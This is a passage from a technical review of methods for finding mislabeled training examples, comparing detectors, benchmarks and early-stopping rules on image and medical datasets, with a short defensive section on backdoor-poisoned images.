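The detector is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It uses only the given label's probability, so the number of classes does not matter. Jia and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 and applied it without retraining to five other image collections, including photographs labelled by web search. Training it further on the new dataset always improved the results, so the probability curves differ somewhat between datasets. A different learning-rate schedule would probably change them too.

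DynaCor, a method by Kim and colleagues, does not need a nearly clean dataset. It copies 10% of the training images, alters each copy slightly, for example by flipping it, and gives it a random label different from the original's given label. A copy gets the correct label only if the original's label was wrong and the random label is the true class. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, this happens for about 4% (0.4/9) of the copies. Adding the copies raises the noise rate of the training data, for example from 9% to about 17%.

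The classifier trains on the originals and the copies together. At each epoch DynaCor records only the sign of the margin, which gives the three photographs in the worked example the sequences ++++, −−++ and −−−+. A small encoder network turns each sequence into a vector. The average vector of the copies becomes the centre of a "noisy" cluster, and the average vector of the originals becomes the centre of a "clean" one. Each original joins the cluster with the nearer centre. Training the encoder then tightens the clusters and pulls the originals judged noisy towards the copies judged noisy.

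Most of the accuracy comes from the planted copies rather than from the learning. On three kinds of noise in CIFAR-10, an encoder with random weights had F1 scores of 93.8%, 91.8% and 78.8%, compared with 94.0%, 92.3% and 79.6% for the fully trained one. Training for too long can lower the score. On CIFAR-100 with image-dependent noise, F1 was 81.7% when Kim and colleagues stopped at the point where the copies and the clean originals were furthest apart, but 61.0% when they continued to the last epoch.

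### Probe sets with known defects

A single suspicion score cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare or blurred image. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, compare each example with several groups of examples whose properties they know. Each group, or probe, has 250 training images:

- typical images, which networks usually classify correctly even without training on them;
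- atypical images, which networks usually get wrong in the same test;
- images with random labels;
- images of pure random noise with random labels;
- images blurred by added noise but still recognisable.

The probes stay in the training set because a network responds differently to images it does not train on. After training, the method puts an example's losses from every epoch into one vector and finds the 20 closest vectors among the probes. If 14 of them belong to the random-label probe, 5 to the atypical probe and 1 to the blurred probe, the method gives the example a 70% probability of having a wrong label, 25% of being atypical and 5% of being blurred. It then assigns the example to the most likely group, so it needs no threshold.

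Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found clearly different curves for the probes, with typical images learned fastest and images with random labels slowest. Among the ordinary training images that matched the random-label probe, some had plainly wrong labels, such as several marked "digital watch". Others showed several objects or barely showed the labelled one. The method cannot separate these ambiguous images from errors, because they behave like errors during training and none of the probes represents a correct but ambiguous label.

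## How well detection works on planted, human and malicious errors

Researchers often test a new suspicion score against only one or two older ones, and at different thresholds, so results from separate papers are hard to compare. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva ran 25 detectors on the same data with the same networks.

### A benchmark with 17 scenarios

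Ten of the scenarios use images, and seven use tables of measurements such as sensor readings. Pickler and colleagues planted the errors in 13 of the 17, and the other four have real errors. Two of those four use CIFAR-10N, the Mechanical Turk labels described in the background, one in the majority-vote version ("aggregate") and one in the noisiest version ("worst"). The other two use Clothing1M and Food-101N, whose labels come from the web pages where the photographs appeared.

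Every detector flags as many examples as there are wrong labels, so for each wrong label it misses, it flags one correct label. The fraction of wrong labels missed therefore measures both kinds of mistake. Flagging at random would miss 80% of the wrong labels at a noise rate of 20%, and 91% at a rate of 9%.

The most consistent detector averages the network's predicted probabilities over all epochs and then computes the logit margin from the averages. The table compares it with the loss at the last epoch and with Confident Learning, a popular method based on cross-validation. The benchmark includes four variants of Confident Learning, and each row shows the one that missed the fewest errors.

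| Data and noise | Averaged probabilities with margin | Last-epoch loss | Confident Learning, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 7.2% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair-flip | 6.1% | 13.3% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 9.5% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair-flip | 17.7% | 49.3% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate, 9% human | 23.4% | 33.9% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10N worst, 40% human | 12.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
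| Clothing1M, 38% web | 28.4% | 32.3% | 33.1% |
| Food-101N, 19% web | 35.1% | 43.8% | 44.5% |

The averaged margin missed fewer errors than cross-validated Confident Learning in all 17 scenarios and fewer than the last-epoch loss in 16, but it was not always the best of the 25 detectors. On Food-101N, averaging the probabilities and then taking the loss did better, missing 33.1% of the errors. On a small table of medical measurements, a detector that clusters loss curves missed 20.9%, while the averaged margin missed 30.6%. But the clustering detectors did much worse on several other datasets.

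The margin helps most with pair-flip noise. When a fifth of the images in a class carry the same wrong label, the network may give that label a probability of about 0.2 and the true class 0.8. A hard clean image might also have a probability of 0.2 for its given label, with the rest spread over many classes at 0.1 or less each. The loss is 1.61 for both images, but the margin is −1.39 for the mislabeled image and at least +0.69 for the clean one.

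The last-epoch loss did fairly well on images because Pickler and colleagues chose the length of each run by accuracy on noisy validation data, so training usually stopped before the network had memorised much. On tabular data on human activity, the network had memorised many errors, and the last-epoch loss missed 33.9% of them while the averaged margin missed 8.3%.

### Whether cross-validation helps

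Confident Learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, needs no record of training. It works as follows:

1. Get each example's predicted probabilities by cross-validation.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. The average is the class's threshold.
3. Treat an example as a likely member of any class whose threshold it exceeds, taking the most probable one if there are several.
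4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and likely class, and use the counts to estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Flag about that many examples. The variants differ in how they choose them.

For example, if images labelled "dog" have an average dog probability of 0.6, an image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.7 counts as a likely dog.

Cross-validation avoids memorisation, but in the benchmark it often made detection worse. With 20% pair-flip noise on CIFAR-10, the margin averaged over epochs missed 8.3% of the errors when a single network scored its own training data, and 18.7% with cross-validation. Pickler and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this is because each network trains on less data and because one network may be more confident than another, so scores from different parts don't combine well into one ranking. Cross-validation did help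 the last-epoch margin on the CIFAR-10N aggregate labels, where the missed fraction fell from 33.4% to 29.9%. Averaging over epochs in a single run reduced it further, to 23.9%.

Some detectors, including Confident Learning, determine how many examples to flag, so comparing them at a fixed number might put them at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues checked this by using the number of examples that Confident Learning flagged. On Food-101N, one variant of Confident Learning missed 52.3% of the errors, while the averaged margin missed 27.3% with the same number of flags.

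They also tried using a small set of examples with verified labels to choose the range of epochs to average over. On the CIFAR-10N aggregate labels, verifying 5% of the training data (about 2,500 images) lowered the missed fraction only from 23.3% to 22.3%. Checking 2,500 suspicious images instead would correct far more errors.

### One result in counts

The CIFAR-10N aggregate set has 4,505 wrong labels among 50,000. When the averaged margin flags 4,505 images, it finds about 3,450 of the errors, misses about 1,055 and flags about 1,055 correct labels. About three in four flagged images are therefore mislabeled. A random sample of the same size would contain about 400 errors.

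If the checker corrects every error among the flagged images, the noise rate falls from 9% to 2.1%. Checking more images would lower it further. In one test with more flags, the averaged margin missed only 11.1% of the errors.

The fraction of wrong labels that a detector misses is hard to compare between noise rates. The detector misses a smaller fraction in the worst CIFAR-10N label set (12.6%) than in the aggregate set, but more than twice as many labels in total. The worst set has about 20,100 wrong labels, so the detector misses about 2,500 of them, and the checker has to look at 20,100 images.

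The benchmark assumes that the user knows the noise rate and that the person checking labels never makes a mistake. Both assumptions are optimistic, the second especially so for images that several annotators have already mislabeled.

### Why human errors are harder to find

CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise has more than twice as many wrong labels as the CIFAR-10N aggregate set. But if every flagged image were given its correct label, 1.4% of the labels in the first set would still be wrong, compared with 2.1% in the second.

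Many randomly planted errors are on clear photographs, where the network soon predicts a different class from the label, but people tend to mislabel unclear photographs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this tendency on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from many annotators for each image. They drew one annotator's label per image, and 5.2% of the labels they examined were wrong. Of these wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels.

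These figures imply that only about a quarter of the labels on the difficult images were wrong. Difficulty is a useful sign of a wrong label, but if a detector flagged every difficult image, about three-quarters of the flagged images would be correctly labeled.

People also tend to confuse similar classes. In CIFAR-100N, a set of human labels for the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, 35% of the wrong labels belong to the same broad group as the true class, such as one kind of tree labeled as another. The detector that Li, Fan and colleagues built found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. When they planted errors in a dataset of 1,000 plant and animal species, the detector found 97% of the labels changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one.

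Majority voting probably makes the remaining errors harder to find, because it removes mistakes that only one of the three annotators made and leaves images that at least two mislabeled. Along with the difference in noise rate, this may help explain why detectors missed a larger share of errors in the aggregate set than in the worst set.

Some labels that the benchmark counts as errors may be correct. The benchmark treats the official label as the truth, even for the about 240 CIFAR-10N images for which all three annotators chose the same different class. If the annotators were right about some of these images, a detector that doesn't flag them is also right, but the benchmark counts each one as a miss.

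Detection can also fail for a whole class. One class in the Clothing1M data has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than chance on it. With so many wrong labels, the network can learn little about what the class looks like before it fits the errors.

### Correct labels that look wrong

Hard examples with correct labels have a high loss for much of training, just as mislabeled examples do, so a high loss threshold misses errors and a low one removes correct examples.

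*Late Stopping* (2023) tries to separate hard clean examples from wrong labels by training for longer and ranking examples by a version of the learning time described in the last section. The network should learn the hard clean examples sooner. In the benchmark, this score missed 47.1% of the errors in the CIFAR-10N aggregate set, while counting the epochs in which the network disagreed with the label missed 23.8%. Predictions fluctuate during training, so the network can first agree with a label by accident.

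*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains that most methods that remove suspicious examples during training start with a few "warm-up" epochs on all the data. The warm-up needs to be long enough for the network to learn the correct labels, but it needs to end before the network starts to fit the wrong ones.

A high loss need not mean a wrong label in other kinds of data either. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) examines the data used to train language models on which of two answers people preferred. Examples with a high loss made the trained model worse. Reversing the labels of the 40% with the highest loss did not solve the problem, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause. A sizeable minority of those labels could still have been wrong. If 30% were, reversing them all would correct that 30% but make the other 70% wrong.

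### Wrong labels that networks learn early

Some wrong labels are easy to learn, although most detectors assume that a network learns wrong labels late. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% planted errors that depended on the content of each image. They recorded when the network first predicted each given label in two epochs in a row, and sorted the 20,000 wrongly labelled images by that time into five groups of 4,000.

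They then trained new networks on each group combined with the 30,000 correctly labelled images. All five datasets had the same noise rate, about 12%, but the network trained with the earliest-learned errors had the lowest test accuracy. A network that had already trained on the correct images also learned this group fastest, so these examples are easy to learn whatever the starting point.

To find out why, Yuan and colleagues looked at the network's features early in training, this time with 20% of the labels wrong. For each wrongly labelled image, they divided its distance to the centre of the class it was labelled as by its distance to the centre of its true class. The median ratio was 0.83 for the errors learned early and 3.92 for the rest. Of the errors learned early, 53.8% were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of the others. One example is an aeroplane photographed against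 the sea and labelled "ship".

A score averaged over training is likely to miss wrong labels that the network itself predicts in most epochs. These errors also do more harm than others, so a detector that misses 23% of the wrong labels may leave more than 23% of the damage.

Yuan and colleagues address this by checking the early-learned examples again with a later version of the network, from the epoch when it starts to overfit. They remove an example if three things are true:

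- its given label has one of the highest losses (the top 10%);
- the network is very confident in its prediction (the top 20%);
- small changes to the pixels barely affect the loss (the lowest 20%).

This also removes some correct examples, but losing them does little harm because the correct examples that a network learns early are plentiful and often similar to each other. The method improved test accuracy on CIFAR and on larger image collections. It can find an error only if the network fits the wrong label early in training and later predicts a different one, so it misses errors that the network keeps fitting throughout.

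### Detectors that use no training record

A detector can avoid memorisation by using a model that never trained on the doubtful labels. SimiFeat (2022) passes every image through a pretrained model, finds the images with the most similar features, and compares their labels. An image labelled "dog" whose neighbours are mostly labelled "cat" is suspicious. LEMoN (2025) uses CLIP to make a similar comparison with both images and text.

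The neighbour vote needs features from a pretrained model that was not trained on the labels being checked. Li, Fan and colleagues tried it with features from a network they had trained on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. The vote flagged 45.0% of the images after two epochs but only 9.0% after 40. By epoch 40, the network had moved the features of mislabelled images towards their wrong classes.

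Li and colleagues compared their signed entropy integral, described in the last section, with these methods. The table gives F1 scores on two datasets with real errors and two in which they changed 20% of the labels to easily confused classes. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the doubtful labels come from written reports, and the majority vote of five radiologists is treated as correct.

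| Detector | Training record? | CIFAR-100N | CheXpert | Skin lesions, 20% planted | Prostate tissue, 20% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed entropy integral | Yes | 81.4% | 83.6% | 59.4% | 78.2% |
| Area under the margin | Yes | 74.5% | 80.3% | 57.2% | 68.3% |
| SimiFeat | No | 79.2% | 70.3% | 48.2% | 61.1% |
| LEMoN | No | 78.4% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 66.7% |
| Confident Learning | No | 67.6% | 68.9% | 43.4% | 60.8% |

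F1 rises with the noise rate, so only scores in the same column are comparable. On CIFAR-100N, flagging every image would already give 57.4%.

The neighbour methods did better than the area under the margin on everyday photographs but worse on all three kinds of medical image. Li and colleagues point out that such methods depend on how well the pretrained model works on the new images, and medical images don't look much like everyday photographs. Their own score also benefits from pretraining, because they compute it while fine-tuning CLIP. When they used an ordinary ResNet-50 instead, the score's F1 on skin lesions was 57.6%, almost the same as that of the area under the margin.

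### Auditing a finished network

Sometimes only the finished network and its training data are available, and the network has already fitted the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues designed a detector for this case. It uses the gradient that each example would produce in some of the network's later layers. If p is the probability of the given label, this gradient equals

$$-(1-p)\,\nabla\varphi,$$

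where φ is the logit of the given label minus a weighted average of the other logits. As the network memorises the label, 1 − p approaches zero and the gradient shrinks, which is why gradient length stops being useful. The detector divides the absolute size of each entry by the total, so that 1 − p cancels. What remains is a pattern of where in the network the example pushes hardest. The detector then does the following:

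1. Average the patterns of all examples with the same given label.
2. For each example, find the other class whose average pattern is most similar to its own.
3. Recompute the example's pattern as if it had that class as its label.
4. Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the given one.

A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern that matches neither class well, because the image shows a cat but the error signal is the one for a dog. The image and the error signal agree when the label is "cat".

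Li, Fan and colleagues tested this on networks that started from ImageNet weights and trained for 40 epochs, by which time they had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. The table gives the AUC for a small vision transformer on human labels:

| Detector | What it needs | CIFAR-10N aggregate | CIFAR-10N worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Finished network | 0.880 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
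| Relabelling test | Finished network | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.912 |
| Confident Learning | Four more training runs | 0.989 | 0.967 | 0.925 |
| Gradient lengths added over training | Five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.934 | 0.920 |
| Loss after epoch 2 | One early checkpoint | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.932 |

The relabelling test recovers most of the signal missing from the final loss, and it takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes for Confident Learning. But the ordinary loss from one checkpoint saved after two epochs did better on all three label sets. The early checkpoint may be less useful for networks trained from scratch, which start with no useful features and take longer to learn the classes.

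A method can rank labels well and still miss most of the errors. On CIFAR-100N, the relabelling test flagged 19.2% of the labels, although 41.3% were wrong. About 96% of its flags were correct, so the flagged share could serve as a rough minimum for the noise rate.

Detection can also combine an example's neighbours with its training record. *LoCaTE* (Chentouf, Zhang and Ghassemi) checks at each epoch whether an example is consistent with its neighbours. It reports F1 scores competitive with other methods and gains in test accuracy of up to seven points. Chentouf's thesis on this work, *Noisy with a Chance of Mislabels* (2025), reports that the method needs only a lightweight classifier and little extra computation.

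### Eye photographs and infant movements

A common plan in medicine is to have a specialist re-check the flagged images. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, tried this on 10,788 photographs of the back of the eye, used to screen for damage from diabetes. They reversed 648 labels (6%), trained a network for eight epochs and summarised each image's losses with six numbers, such as the average and the largest drop. A clustering algorithm then divided the images into two groups.

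The suspicious group had 980 images and included 488 of the 648 errors. A specialist checking the group would find errors in about half of the images, compared with about 6% of a random sample. The method missed errors on diseased eyes with small lesions or poor image quality, and on healthy eyes with water spots or reflections. A tired doctor might also get these images wrong, so the method could miss more of the errors that doctors really make.

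Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation*, looked for errors in the marked positions of babies' joints. Doctors can spot early signs of neurological problems from the way premature babies move, and software can measure these movements if it locates the joints in video. The team marked 12 joints in 7,563 frames of 65 babies, then planted errors by moving some marks or swapping left with right.

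The detector trains a network to predict which joint is at each marked position and which side of the body it is on. A misplaced mark doesn't match the image around it, so its loss behaves differently during training. The F1 score for detecting misplaced marks was 90% to 91% at noise rates from 10% to 40%, but for swapped sides it fell from 89% to 70% as the noise rate rose.

Different errors show up in different losses, and a training record can reveal an error only if the error conflicts with something the network is learning to predict. When Cardinale and colleagues used only the timing of the loss for naming the joint, their F1 score for detecting swapped sides was 0.1%, because a left knee marked as a right knee is still labeled as a knee.

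### Whether removing flagged examples helps

Removing flagged examples discards some correct labels along with the wrong ones. To measure the overall effect, Cardinale and colleagues misplaced some of the joint marks in 14,000 images from COCO, a varied set of everyday photographs. They trained a standard pose model with and without the flagged marks and tested it on clean data. Average precision measures how accurately the model locates joints, and higher is better.

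| Noise rate | F1 of the detector | Average precision, all marks | Average precision, flagged marks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.0% | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| 20% | 67.0% | 0.544 | 0.618 |
| 30% | 73.3% | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| 40% | 78.4% | 0.522 | 0.573 |

Removing the labels grouped as suspicious made the model worse when 10% of labels were wrong and better at higher noise rates. Cardinale and colleagues suspect that the clustering algorithm caused the worse result. It tends to make groups of similar size, so when only 10% of labels are wrong, it puts many correct ones in the suspicious group.

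Li, Fan and colleagues had better results because few of the images they flagged were correctly labelled. In all 22 of their tests with noisy labels, removing the flagged images and retraining raised accuracy, by 11.5 points on average. The same vision transformer gained 1.7 points on the CIFAR-10N aggregate labels, 17.0 on the worst ones and 1.9 on Food-101N. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. When the labels were clean, the method removed at most 1.2% of the images and made almost no difference to accuracy.

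However, the retrained networks were compared with networks that had trained well past their best accuracy. Stopping earlier would probably have prevented some of the loss of accuracy without removing any examples, so the gains are likely to be smaller for someone who already stops early.

Correcting flagged labels is safer than removing them, because wrongly flagging a label then wastes only the checker's time. After Zhang, Shou and colleagues corrected the 488 errors they had found, the retrained network classified 1,351 of 1,400 test images correctly, compared with 1,343 for the network trained on the noisy labels and 1,352 for one trained on fully correct labels. The gain of eight images is too small to prove much, especially as each figure is the best of 30 epochs on the test set. Only 6% of the labels had been wrong, so they had lowered accuracy only slightly.

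### Deliberate errors

The benchmark includes no attacks, although some of its planted errors resemble them. Labels that an attacker flips at random are the same as symmetric noise, which most detectors handle well. An attacker who always changes one class into another produces errors closest to pair-flip noise, where the choice of score matters more.

Jørgensen and colleagues tested influence functions on one-way errors of this kind. For one misclassified handwritten digit, the ten training images with the most harmful influence all had flipped labels. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did. Since 20% of the training labels were flipped, ten images picked at random would include three or more flipped labels about a third of the time, so the X-ray example is weak evidence that the method works.

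In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples share a patch, or trigger, that gives the network a simple rule to learn, so it may fit them faster than ordinary examples. A low loss, which usually suggests a correct label, would then be misleading. Suppose a network gives the label of a poisoned image probabilities of 0.8, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99 over four epochs. The image's mean loss is 0.07, lower than the 0.16 of the easy clean photograph in the last section's example, so a detector based on loss would rank it among the images most likely to be labelled correctly.

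*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that networks fitted poisoned examples much faster than clean ones, so its method flags a small group of examples with the lowest loss early in training. Easy clean examples also have a low loss. To separate them from poisoned ones, the method reverses the update whenever an example's loss falls below a set level, which pushes the loss back up. Clean examples then tend to stay near that level, while the loss of many poisoned ones still drops below it. Finally, the method trains the network to unlearn the link between the trigger and the label.

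This approach works only if the network learns the trigger faster than the ordinary features of the class. If it learns both at about the same speed, poisoned examples won't be at either end of the ranking.

Cross-validation is unlikely to help with backdoors. If poisoned examples are spread over all the parts of the data, each network learns the trigger from the parts it trains on and then predicts the attacker's label for the held-out poisoned examples. Confident Learning would count these predictions as agreeing with the given labels. A neighbour search in the features of a separate pretrained model has a better chance, in principle, because that model has not learned to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. If the trigger changes little of the image, a poisoned photograph of a cat should still have mostly cats as its neighbours.

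## Telling from a whole run that errors are being fitted

The scores in the last two sections rank individual examples. Someone supervising a training run may also want to know whether the data contain wrong labels, how many there are, and when the network starts to memorise them. These are separate questions, because a stopping rule can work well without giving any evidence that labels are wrong, and an estimate of the noise rate doesn't show when memorisation begins.

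An experimenter who knows the true labels can plot the memorised fraction to see when the network fits the wrong labels. Methods that don't need the true labels use a noisy validation set (held-out examples with labels as unreliable as those in the training set), a batch of unlabelled inputs, or only the logs of the run.

### What a noisy validation set can show

A noisy validation set gives the wrong accuracy but often the right moment to stop. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that with symmetric noise at rate ε and K classes, a classifier's error on the noisy labels depends on its error on clean labels as follows:

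$$E_{\text{noisy}}=\varepsilon+\left(1-\frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}\right)E_{\text{clean}}.$$

This relationship is linear, so the epoch with the highest noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy, as long as the factor in brackets is positive. With ten classes, that means a noise rate below 90%.

Accuracy also changes less when it is measured on noisy labels. By the formula, the 30.6-point fall in clean test accuracy that Baygorrea and Gomes measured on MNIST at 40% noise would appear as a 17-point fall on noisy labels. At 80% noise, a one-point change in clean accuracy changes noisy accuracy by 0.11 points, or about half an image in a validation set of 500. A small validation set is therefore less reliable when noise is heavy. At 80% noise, stopping by noisy validation gave a test accuracy 0.8 points below that of the best epoch when the set had 5,000 images, 2.0 points below with 1,000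 and 3.8 points below with 500.

Toner and Storkey also prove that no other type of noise gives the same guarantee for every dataset and every set of classifiers. When they trained decision trees on data with 42% pair-flip noise, the depth with the best noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracy peaked almost together, and they can't fully explain why.

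Part of the reason may be that a network close to the best possible noisy accuracy can make few mistakes on the true labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that, when label errors depend only on the true class, the clean error is at most the shortfall from the best possible noisy accuracy divided by the smallest lead. The lead is how much more often a class receives its true label than a given wrong one. With 45% pair-flip noise, the best noisy accuracy is 55% and the lead is 10 points, so a classifier that scores 54% has a clean accuracy of at least 90%.

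Toner and Storkey tested stopping when noisy validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs, using ten noisy datasets with six loss functions each. In 93% of the 60 combinations, the result was at least as good as stopping with clean validation labels, or the two ranges of uncertainty overlapped. With only three runs per combination, overlap is a lenient test. In one case, average accuracy was 53.9% with noisy validation and 75.1% with clean validation, but the ranges overlapped because the noisy validation results varied so much between runs.

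Stopping early did not always help, even with clean validation labels. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end gave higher accuracy with all six loss functions than stopping early with either kind of validation set. Ten epochs was probably too short a wait for an improvement there.

When validation labels are noisy, comparing different models is riskier than comparing epochs of one model. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a case with 40% image-dependent noise in which noisy validation labels would have led to choosing the worse of two classifiers. The better one scored 45.9% on the noisy labels but 69.9% on clean ones.

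A noisy validation score can also help when labels are missing. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) studies satellite images that show several things but have only one recorded label each. Its method treats the peak of the noisy validation score as the end of early learning.

### Stopping without validation data

A validation set takes examples away from training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this with a method called Label Wave, which uses only the network's predictions on its training set:

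1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average the count over the last few epochs to smooth it.
3. Save the network whenever this average reaches a new low.
4. Stop when the average has not reached a new low for a set number of epochs, and go back to the saved network.

The number of changed predictions falls at first because the predictions settle as the network learns the general pattern. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, since this also disturbs its predictions for other examples. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled images became unstable after this point. The number falls again later, as the predictions settle on the given labels, so the method looks for the first minimum.

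With symmetric and image-dependent noise at rates from 20% to 80%, Label Wave chose networks within one percentage point of the best test accuracy in the run. The same was true on Clothing1M and on the human labels of CIFAR-10N. In two of the other settings, the chosen network's reported accuracy is higher than the reported maximum, which can't happen within the same runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

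Label Wave also beat noisy validation on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. It reached 81.6% test accuracy, compared with 80.3% for validation with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. Much of this gain comes from training on all the data, so using validation to choose the number of epochs and then retraining on everything could recover part of it.

Yuan and colleagues say their method does not apply when there is very little or no label noise, because the count may then not rise clearly. They add that early stopping may not be needed in such cases.

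A newer method measures whether training examples still push the weights in a consistent direction. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, take the update that would best reduce the loss on one example and compute its cosine similarity with the current weights, using only the output layer. The score for an epoch is

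$$\frac{\text{mean similarity}}{\text{excess kurtosis}+1.2}.$$

Excess kurtosis is high when a few examples have extreme values, and it lowers the score. At a mean similarity of 0.2, the score is 0.17 if the excess kurtosis is 0 but 0.05 if it is 3. A falling score suggests that the network is fitting individual examples.

Hölzl and colleagues report that stopping by this score matched or beat most rules based on validation sets. They tested two types of image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with human labels, and ImageNet. Computing the score added about 2.5 seconds to an ImageNet epoch, while checking a validation set of 1% of the data took 16 seconds.

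### A peak in prediction complexity

Baygorrea and Gomes tested another signal that needs only the training predictions. The statistical complexity of a prediction is its entropy multiplied by its distance from a uniform guess:

$$C(p)=\left(-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right)\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\sum_k\Big(p_k-\frac1K\Big)^2\right).$$

Complexity is zero when the network considers every class equally likely or is certain of one class. With ten classes, it is highest, at 0.25, when one class has a probability of about 0.76 and the others share the rest equally. The average complexity over the training set therefore rises and then falls as the network becomes more confident. The proposed rule was to stop training at the peak of this average.

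The rule passed the test the researchers had set in advance, but the test was easy because it compared the rule only with training to the end and with stopping when the training loss levelled off, both of which let the network memorise many wrong labels. The researchers later added noisy validation and Label Wave to the comparison. The table shows how much clean test accuracy was lost, in percentage points, compared with the best epoch. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

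| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train to the end | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Peak in complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The complexity rule matched the others at 20% and 40% noise but failed at higher rates, because the peak in complexity came later as noise rose, while the best epoch came slightly earlier. Between 20% and 80% noise, the peak moved from epoch 3.7 to epoch 31.8.

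Confidence probably explains where the rule fails. At noise rates of 40% and above, the peak came when the network's average confidence was about 0.6. A network that has learned only the general pattern, and whose probabilities match the label frequencies, would have a confidence of about 0.8 at 20% noise, 0.6 at 40% and 0.4 at 60%. At 60% noise, a network can therefore reach 0.6 only by memorising. At high noise rates, Baygorrea and Gomes could not separate the rise in confidence from memorisation.

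With pair-flip noise, the peak came within the first two epochs, before the network had finished learning. Stopping there lost 4 to 5 points, while the other two rules lost 0.7 to 2.0.

Label Wave has a weakness at high noise too. At 80% noise, averaging the count over five epochs delayed the stop by about two epochs and increased the drop in accuracy from 1.1 to 5.6 points. Baygorrea and Gomes used clean labels, which someone with only noisy data doesn't have, to choose the version without averaging.

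### Susceptibility to random labels

The stopping rules look for a turning point, but they don't measure how much a network has memorised. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, do this indirectly by testing how easily the network fits new random labels. They call the measure susceptibility, and compute it as follows:

1. Take a mini-batch of unlabelled inputs, or of training inputs without their labels, and give each one a random label.
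2. After each epoch of ordinary training, compute the network's loss on this batch.
3. Make a copy of the network, take one training step on the batch with the copy, and compute the loss again.
4. Record how far the loss fell, discard the copy and continue ordinary training.
5. Average the recorded falls over all epochs so far.

If Φ is the loss on the batch, W<sub>τ</sub> the weights after epoch τ and W′<sub>τ</sub> the weights of the copy after its extra step, then the susceptibility at epoch t is

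$$\zeta(t)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big[\Phi(W_\tau)-\Phi(W'_\tau)\big].$$

The averaging makes the susceptibility slow to react. If the loss falls by 0.1 in each of the first nine epochs and by 0.5 in the tenth, the susceptibility rises only from 0.10 to 0.14.

Forouzesh and colleagues trained two copies of the same type of network on CIFAR-10, one with clean labels and the other with 50% label noise. They then trained each on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on noisy labels predicted "cat" after two steps, and the other after 99. They also analysed a two-layer network mathematically and found that the more noise its original training labels contained, the faster it fitted a new set of random labels.

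On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the networks' accuracy on the wrong labels in their training set. In a ResNet, it rose sharply as this accuracy rose, so it could show when memorisation started.

Low susceptibility alone does not identify a good network, since one that always gives the same answer also resists random labels. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore look for networks with above-average training accuracy and below-average susceptibility. The table compares them with networks that had above-average values of both:

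| Data | Test accuracy, low susceptibility | Test accuracy, high susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% planted noise | 76.0% | 70.6% |
| Clothing1M | 61.8% | 57.9% |
| Animal-10N (web images of animals) | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10N | 87.2% | 85.4% |

Choosing networks with the help of the true labels gave 77.9% on the planted noise, only slightly better. Forouzesh and colleagues did not measure memorisation on the three datasets with real errors, so those results show only that the method chose networks with better test accuracy.

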